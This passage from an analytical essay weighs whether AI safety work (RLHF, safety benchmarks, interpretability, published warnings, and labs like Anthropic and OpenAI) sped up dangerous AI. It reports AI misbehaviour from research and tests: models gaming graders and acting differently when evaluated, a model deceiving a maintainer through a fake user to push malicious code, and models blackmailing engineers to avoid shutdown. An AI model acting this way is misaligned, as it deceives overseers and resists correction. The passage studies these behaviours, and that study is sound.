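A stronger substitute for full RLHF was the method used to train OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which imitated the answers human reviewers had rated highest. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the model's successor, trained with full RLHF, was only modestly better. But the substitute also relied on human ratings, so it may owe something to RLHF research.

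Habryka thought that Sydney, the erratic chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, showed what happened without RLHF. This view relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

A better test would train one copy of a base model with RLHF and another with the best available imitation method, then let ordinary and hostile users try both. How often a model produces appalling output may matter more here than its average quality, because a company can't sell a chatbot that threatens its customers. Internal plans at Google and Microsoft from before November 2022 would also help by showing how much the companies already meant to spend.

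Without that evidence, a reasonable guess is that a similarly popular chatbot would have appeared a few months to two years later. GPT-4, a much stronger model, came out less than four months after ChatGPT, and Christiano thought its release would have gotten people's attention anyway. A two-year delay in chatbots would have delayed powerful AI by less than two years, because companies were already building larger models.

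A critic in the same discussion argued that Christiano's work had achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm if they would not. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits. His logic was right, but it limits his own defence, because if RLHF came a year early, both its commercial effects and the safety research that built on it came up to a year early. A shorter head start shrinks both the harm and the benefit, so we can't tell from its length which is larger.

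The benefit was also smaller than Christiano had hoped. He conceded that most follow-up research had not worked well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He said the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on something else.

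### Did it hide deeper problems?

The second charge is that RLHF teaches a model to look good to its raters, which is not the same as being safe. Christiano agreed that such models would probably seek high ratings, even by harmful means. But he thought that without RLHF, developers would have covered up the same faults with cruder tricks, and that RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of AI misleading its overseers for researchers to study.

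Some of the early evidence against RLHF was poor. One critic cited a loss of variety in a model's answers, but the model was text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitation rather than RLHF. The same critic cited an Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF expressed a wish to avoid being shut down, but another commenter noted that the study had found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF.

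The charge looks stronger now that models can recognise a test. Christiano has said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A human rater's approval is a proxy for a helpful answer, as steady heartbeats were for survival.

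### The method in 2026

Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*, last checked in November 2026, describes RLHF as a common way to finish training a chatbot. It warns that reward models can pick up people's preference for long answers and for answers that agree with them. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods or replace parts of it. Some train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, and some have AI systems do much of the judging. For mathematics and programming, developers often reward a model for passing an automatic check, such as a program's tests.

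These methods still train a model to score well. In November 2026 Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They said that training rewards a model for a high score and not for helping people, and that more capable models are learning to game the grading.

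Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. During the test, Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code online, then invented a fake user to persuade a human maintainer to accept it. The test shows that a model will deceive people to complete a task. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because developers now train models like Claude with many kinds of reward.

The warning is consistent with Christiano's earlier views. He wrote in 2023 that he had expected since 2015 that simple versions of this training would run into trouble, and he had always meant RLHF as a first step. But the later steps have not solved the problem. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

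Others are more positive about what training has achieved so far. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), though he was still very worried about future ones. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, still works on ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves. In an August 2026 debate recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), he strongly disagreed that aligning superhuman AI is beyond today's institutions.

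### A side effect, and perhaps a reversal

RLHF clearly crosses the lowest threshold of harm, any unwanted effect, because of its capability spillover.

The middle threshold was documented harm to a population. The nearest equivalent here is evidence that RLHF measurably shortened the time people had to prepare for dangerous AI. RLHF probably did shorten that time, by a few days to a few months, but that range comes from informed guesses and nobody has measured the effect.

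It is unclear whether RLHF did net harm. Without it or a close substitute, today's models would be less helpful and less honest. That is a real benefit, but a modest one if the main danger comes from much more capable systems. For those systems, RLHF's net effect depends almost entirely on whether the methods that built on it work. The knapweed gall flies fed mice for decades before the weed declined, but they may have helped the native plants in the end. RLHF could turn out the same way, but if Christiano is right about the next three years, its successors have much less time.

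## Safety benchmarks, interpretability and published warnings: spillovers that can be measured

Researchers can partly measure the spillovers of some other safety work, which no one has managed for RLHF. They can compare test scores across dozens of models, or train the same model with and without a particular kind of text.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. A safety benchmark is supposed to show whether a model is, for example, honest or unbiased. But if a model can score better just by being more capable, its developer can pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested which safety benchmarks allow this.

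They first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that here finds the weights that spread the models out as far as possible:

Capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

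Here *z*₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first test and *w*₁ is that test's weight. The combined score captured about 71% of the variation in results, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. A higher safety score always means a safer model. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability looks much like another capability test.

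| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (for research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
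| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

A benchmark's scoring rule can matter as much as its questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.05. This is because the Brier score adds the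 calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

### What the correlations leave open

These figures show that capable models do well on many safety tests, but not that safety work makes models more capable. Greater capability may instead raise safety scores, or rich companies may buy both more computing power and more safety training. To measure a spillover directly, researchers would have to apply a safety method to one copy of a model and compare its capabilities with those of an untreated copy.

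A high correlation can be good news, because it suggests that a problem will shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues accept this, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. On that view, work on a highly correlated benchmark is mostly wasted, but not necessarily harmful.

The argument for harm is that benchmarks steer money and effort, so a safety team rewarded for raising its TruthfulQA score may end up just building a more capable model. This is plausible, but the correlations between safety benchmark scores and general capability only show what could go wrong, as host-range tests do. They don't measure how much harm results.

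Later studies support the basic worry. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One was BBQ, which is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests.

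Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked the models differently. Whether two benchmarks agreed depended more on how they scored answers than on what they were meant to measure. Low agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated faults.

Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied safety tests for AI agents, which are systems that act by using software tools. Two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, so their correlations of 0.8 are unlikely to be due to chance, but one of 0.3 could easily be.

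In one of these tests, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether they behaved safely. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score.

Better tests are possible. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from some of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, separates honesty from knowledge. It asks a model a factual question neutrally, then pressures it to give a different answer. A false answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's earlier answer, so a model isn't penalised for ignorance. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A developer can't raise that honesty score just by building a larger model. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety.

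### When a test becomes a target

A test made for safety research can end up measuring general progress. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and its creators hoped it would help researchers practise supervising AI systems that know more than the researchers do. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between GPQA scores and capability, and Wang and colleagues use GPQA simply to measure what a model knows. Developers who compete on GPQA are competing to make models better at science. The spillover is probably small, though, because without GPQA they would have competed on some other hard science test.

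Results on tests of dangerous capabilities can be read as measures of risk or of ability. The WMDP figure in the table is negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the score, so that knowing less counted as safer. Without the reversal, the same result would show that the best models know the most biology. A high score on a hacking test might alarm a government and impress an investor. But investors also see the model itself, its sales and its results on ordinary tests, so it's hard to tell whether the warning brought in any money. Comparing similar models whose developers did and didn't publish such results would give better evidence. Without that evidence, the idea that danger tests work as advertisements is only a reasonable suspicion.

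There is better evidence about a behavioural test that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI models, including its own, sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers who were about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after the company trained it on scenarios like those in the test. In unfamiliar situations, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. The heart drugs similarly removed the warning sign without curing the patient. The paper calls training on scenarios close to the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

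The researchers got better results by training an experimental model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. A developer can therefore respond to a bad result without ruining the test, but has to resist training on imitations of it.

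### Interpretability and new model designs

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Safety researchers hope to use it to find hidden goals or deception. But people who understand how a model works can also improve it more easily.

The best-known example began with induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, argued that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. In December 2022 another group drew on interpretability research to design H3, an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. H3 can handle longer texts. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 to the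 safety community as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical.

One commenter replied to the case study that although interpretability had also been credited for other advances, none had contributed to the leading models. That defence was fair in 2023 but is weaker now, because Nvidia and other companies have since used Mamba, a later design that built on H3, in their models, usually mixed with parts of an ordinary transformer. Still, induction heads were only one of many ideas behind Mamba, and its designers might well have developed it without them.

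*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives interpretability much more credit. It reports that close study of attention patterns in models, including the concentration of attention on a few particular tokens, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of this study was informal, and people trying to build better models would have done some of it anyway. The improvements are therefore good evidence that understanding models helps people improve them, but weaker evidence that safety researchers sped up progress.

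Another reply to the case study argued that interpretability had improved alignment as rarely as it had improved capabilities, and that far more papers used it for capabilities. If so, the spillover to capabilities could be small and still outweigh the benefit to alignment.

In 2023 safety researchers also debated whether to keep some findings private. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* saw no reason to treat interpretability as especially dangerous. They thought that, as in any other field, people should withhold a finding if they strongly suspect it will advance capabilities. The commenter who defended interpretability's record was more cautious about publishing. They argued that so few advances still work in large models that we learn little from each case, but a single one that did could matter a great deal.

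The relative size of the two fields gives some reason to publish safety research. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that workforce would grow by only 10%. But secrecy might halve the pace of safety research, because researchers build on one another's results. The argument is weaker because some ideas matter much more than others. The transformer came from a single paper with eight authors, and a comparable discovery by a safety team would affect capabilities far more than the team's size suggests.

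The evidence suggests a small contribution to some newer model designs, but no one has measured an acceleration in any of these cases or shown that they brought powerful AI forward by even a week. It seems sensible to decide case by case and to be most cautious with findings that suggest a cheaper or better way to build models.

### Can warnings about AI make it worse?

Language models learn from internet text, which includes novels about murderous computers and essays by safety researchers warning about real AI systems. A model might learn from these texts that an AI is expected to behave dangerously.

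Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model two sets of scenarios, thousands in total, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set only.

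| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI clearly helped. But the filter took out news and science fiction as well as safety warnings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings. Adding documents about bad AI made no difference in the second set of scenarios. The ordinary model also did only slightly better than chance, picking the misaligned action just under half the time.

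Developers normally follow this first stage, called pretraining, with post-training, which teaches the model how to behave. When Tice and colleagues did this and told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on documents about good AI. The model pretrained on extra documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one, so the effect of those documents had changed sign. This may be because a model that can recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

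That result may not be stable. When the researchers added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training. A forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that further training on harmless material moved models back towards their earlier rates of misalignment.

This experiment also measured capability spillover directly. The ordinary model averaged 0.49 on seven capability tests, while the models trained on text about good AI averaged 0.45–0.47. The method seems to have made the models slightly less capable, but each version was too expensive to train more than once, so the gap could be due to chance.

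### Does later training swamp the effect?

Some of the test scenarios came from *AI 2027*, a story about an AI takeover by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group had already defended its writing in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), which argued that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and that one more story makes a negligible difference. It cited an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents saying that Claude cheats on tasks made the model cheat more, but post-training aimed at the model's behaviour then removed most of the effect.

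OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives this view some support. The researchers trained three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, one on the same number about bad AI, and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason on mathematics and programming problems. Afterwards, the copies still differed in the expected order on questions like those in the documents. In more realistic conversations, the copies that had read about good and bad AI mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the copies acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

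Kutasov and colleagues found a case where pretraining seems to have mattered more. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model acted as an agent. They think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from stories because the situation was unfamiliar. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

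Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic publicly blamed the behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't quite establish that, because good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. Kutasov and colleagues mainly suspect science fiction, not safety research.

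The two companies' results are compatible if post-training overrides pretraining only in the situations it covers. OpenAI also left out safety training altogether, and its documents differed from Anthropic's. So the AI Futures Project is probably right that one essay makes almost no difference, but too confident that post-training will correct any remaining effect.

The harm from published warnings is probably small, and developers have a fairly easy way to offset it. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding examples of AI behaving well only in the last tenth of pretraining, without filtering out any warnings. Developers can also remove particular texts before they train the next model, whereas nobody could remove cane toads once they had spread.

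## AI companies founded for safety

DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) were founded partly out of worry about AI's dangers, and all three are now among the leading AI developers. If their founders caused dangerous AI to arrive years earlier, that would matter far more than any spillover from a benchmark or an interpretability paper.

### Three foundings

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London. In 2011 Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis and Legg met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference held by the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. Elon Musk invested too, and said he mainly wanted to keep an eye on the technology. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got it to promise to set up an ethics board and keep their work out of military use.

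Musk and the investor Sam Altman did not want Google to control the technology. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that AI development almost certainly could not be stopped, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. That December they and several researchers launched OpenAI as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. But donors gave less than a fifth of the billion, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024 and became a more traditional for-profit company in 2025, ArcaMax reports.

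Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and left in 2020, partly because he thought it was putting speed and sales ahead of safety. He and other former OpenAI staff, including his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funded AI safety research, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public good against profit, and later let a Long-Term Benefit Trust choose some of the board. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes their plan as a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The founders hoped to show that a careful company could succeed, so that rivals would compete on safety in a "race to the top".

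OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind's sale, and Anthropic's founders were reacting to OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute and is one of the best-known people warning about AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but if he was even partly right, warnings about AI helped start the race to build it.

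### How a careful company can speed up a race

A developer with a year's lead can spend some of that year on testing. A close rival takes away that extra time, even if the rival is careful, because the leader still fears being overtaken.

A new company may also bring in money and people that would otherwise have stayed out of AI development. Some researchers who would refuse a job at an ordinary AI company will join one with a safety mission, and some of them might otherwise have done safety research at a university. Revenue from customers then pays for more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and Todd put the pace in early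 2026 at 8-fold a year. This acceleration is consistent with Anthropic having enlarged the market, although many of its customers would presumably have bought from OpenAI otherwise.

Success also shows rivals what is possible. Google already had chatbots of its own, but released one only after ChatGPT took off.

A company that wants to study the most advanced models has to build them or get access to them, so these effects are hard to separate from the safety work, like the live scale insects that came with the Florida nurseryman's beetles.

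### What it can offer in return

Some safety research requires the newest models. For instance, Anthropic's experiments on why Claude blackmailed people depended on retraining it in ways an outsider could not have without the company's help.

A safety-minded company can also set an example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, has since piloted risk assessments with five companies, including Meta and Amazon. This is decent evidence of Anthropic's influence, but METR had helped to develop the idea of such policies, so outsiders might have persuaded OpenAI or Google even if Anthropic had not gone first.

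Anthropic's record on AI legislation is mixed. In 2025 it endorsed a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A year earlier it had asked legislators to soften a stronger bill. It gave that bill qualified support only after they changed it, and the governor then vetoed it.

### Twice as fast

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying data on unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

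The main public evidence is Anthropic's combined score on many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

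Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the software. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, then

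Speed of software progress = √(amount of labour)

so going three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, guesses that AI now gives Anthropic's researchers about a tenfold boost, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold. The square root is a modelling assumption, so neither number should carry much weight alone.

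METR measured Anthropic's own pace, not how much Anthropic has sped up other companies. If OpenAI and Google are getting similar help from their own models, closing Anthropic would slow the field only a little. The finding still counts against the founders' plan, because a careful company was supposed to create more time for safety work, and Anthropic is now using up the available time faster. AI can speed up safety research too, but probably less where it is hard to say what a right answer looks like.

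The most useful figure for judging this would be the share of computing power that Anthropic spends on safety. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion. The company also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are a sensible precaution in a race, but they mean the public has to trust METR on the central finding.

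### Anthropic's threshold and its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. One way to meet it is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said in a published assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold by itself.

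Expecting a doubling is a better trigger than observing one, because benchmark scores only show a speed-up after the research behind it is finished. In a 2 November amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. Its public risk report in August had put the speed-up at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less sure and called more than double plausible. By METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. In May,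 METR had judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Zinner lists what the company plans to do instead, including recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, testing its models' alignment systematically and publishing risk reports for outside review. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

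Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was abandoning a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a lone pause might only let a less careful developer take the lead. But that argument also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, because it already had fast-moving rivals. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic had more to lose from a pause. Nine months after dropping the promise, the company reached a threshold that it had designed as an early warning.

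### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement centred on that contradiction. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit also accused Anthropic of weakening its safety policy in February and lobbying against strong safety bills.

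*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They include the RLHF researcher Geoffrey Irving and Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Guillaume Verdon also signed, but he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he presumably does not object to Anthropic's speed. Such a broad coalition is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic's account of itself. But the signatories do not agree on what the danger is, so their support is weak evidence that the company has made AI more dangerous.

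The factual part of the charge is mostly right. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Some staff had reached a similar view. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned publicly in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026).

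Amodei made Anthropic's own case in his September essay, two months before the statement. He writes that the company has always spent a substantial fraction of its effort on safety and has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of hype, but he concedes that this is no longer enough. He had become convinced that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The chief executive of a leading AI company may get more attention for that request than an outside critic would, which is one of the benefits the founders hoped for. That attention will matter much more if his rivals or a government act on the request.

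### What would have happened without them

The best defence of founding Anthropic is that powerful AI was coming anyway, so the world was better off with a careful developer among the leaders. Anthropic has called this a "calculated bet", in a passage that programmers' forum commenter kouteiheika quotes with scorn. The bet succeeds only if the founders barely changed when powerful AI arrives but did make its development safer.

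Critics reply that "coming anyway" became true largely because safety-minded people kept acting on it. Few investors would fund a company to build AGI in 2010. Google had the talent and the technology in the late 2010s but little reason to hurry until OpenAI gave it one. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's GPT models, so they had helped create the race they later joined. On this view, the field would have stayed smaller and slower without safety-minded people, and no safety research so far has made up for the lost years.

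Both sides can cite the events of 2022. Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude that spring and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot boom by about half a year at most. That supports the claim that one company's caution changes little. But OpenAI had also been founded for safety, and if nobody had started it, Anthropic's restraint might have lasted much longer.

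The answer therefore differs between the companies. The criticism is strongest for DeepMind and OpenAI, which entered when the field was small. They probably brought powerful AI forward by more than the days or months debated for RLHF, though nobody has a reliable estimate. The defence is strongest for Anthropic in 2021, when OpenAI and Google were already building large models. It has weakened since, because Anthropic is now a leading developer, and leading developers affect the pace of AI progress far more than newcomers do.

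A company founded for safety reduces risk only if several things go right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company has a 30% chance of being in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and that the risk of catastrophe would be 15% if it led and 20% otherwise. Founding it then lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points (0.3 × 5). But if founding it also makes AI dangerous six months sooner, it does net harm if each lost month adds more than 0.25 points. The 15% also assumes that the company will still be careful when it leads, so each safety commitment it gives up before then reduces the benefit without reducing the harm from the lost time.

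### What founders can take back

Nobody could remove the cactus moth from the Caribbean once it had bred there. A company is easier to stop in principle, because its staff can switch off a training run the same day and a government can shut the company down, but founders have found it hard even to change a company's direction.

DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for more independence from Google, which ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power over the company and used it in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many expecting jobs at Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. His return showed that a board's power is of little use if the staff and the main investor can take the work elsewhere, though the dispute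 was not simply about safety.

Anthropic's founders have kept more control. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares lets them largely run the company, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They could therefore slow down even if outside shareholders objected.

These companies' contracts would make a pause expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of that is in arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026), which leaves about $680 billion in firmer commitments. The company owes $69.8 billion within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion,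 or about $68 billion a year, which would not quite cover those payments, even before salaries and other costs. It had about $131 billion in hand before it sold shares to the public, so it could survive a short pause. In a long one, it would have to break contracts or find investors willing to pay for idle computers.

An AI company depends on sales, so it can keep growing whether or not it makes AI safer, unlike the vedalia beetle, which died off with its pest. If Anthropic closed, its researchers could take what they know to OpenAI or Google, whose spending plans would remain. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

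## Safety work that brings deployment forward or concentrates power

Some safety work may do harm by succeeding, rather than through a side effect such as capability spillover. A company that has solved a safety problem has one less reason to hold back a new system. A method that keeps AI under human control also gives more power to the people who control it.

### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can see from those they can't in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Leaders are unlikely to release a system with an unsolved problem they understand, such as a chatbot that helps terrorists make biological weapons, but they may well release one whose problems are obscure. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time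 to work on the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value.

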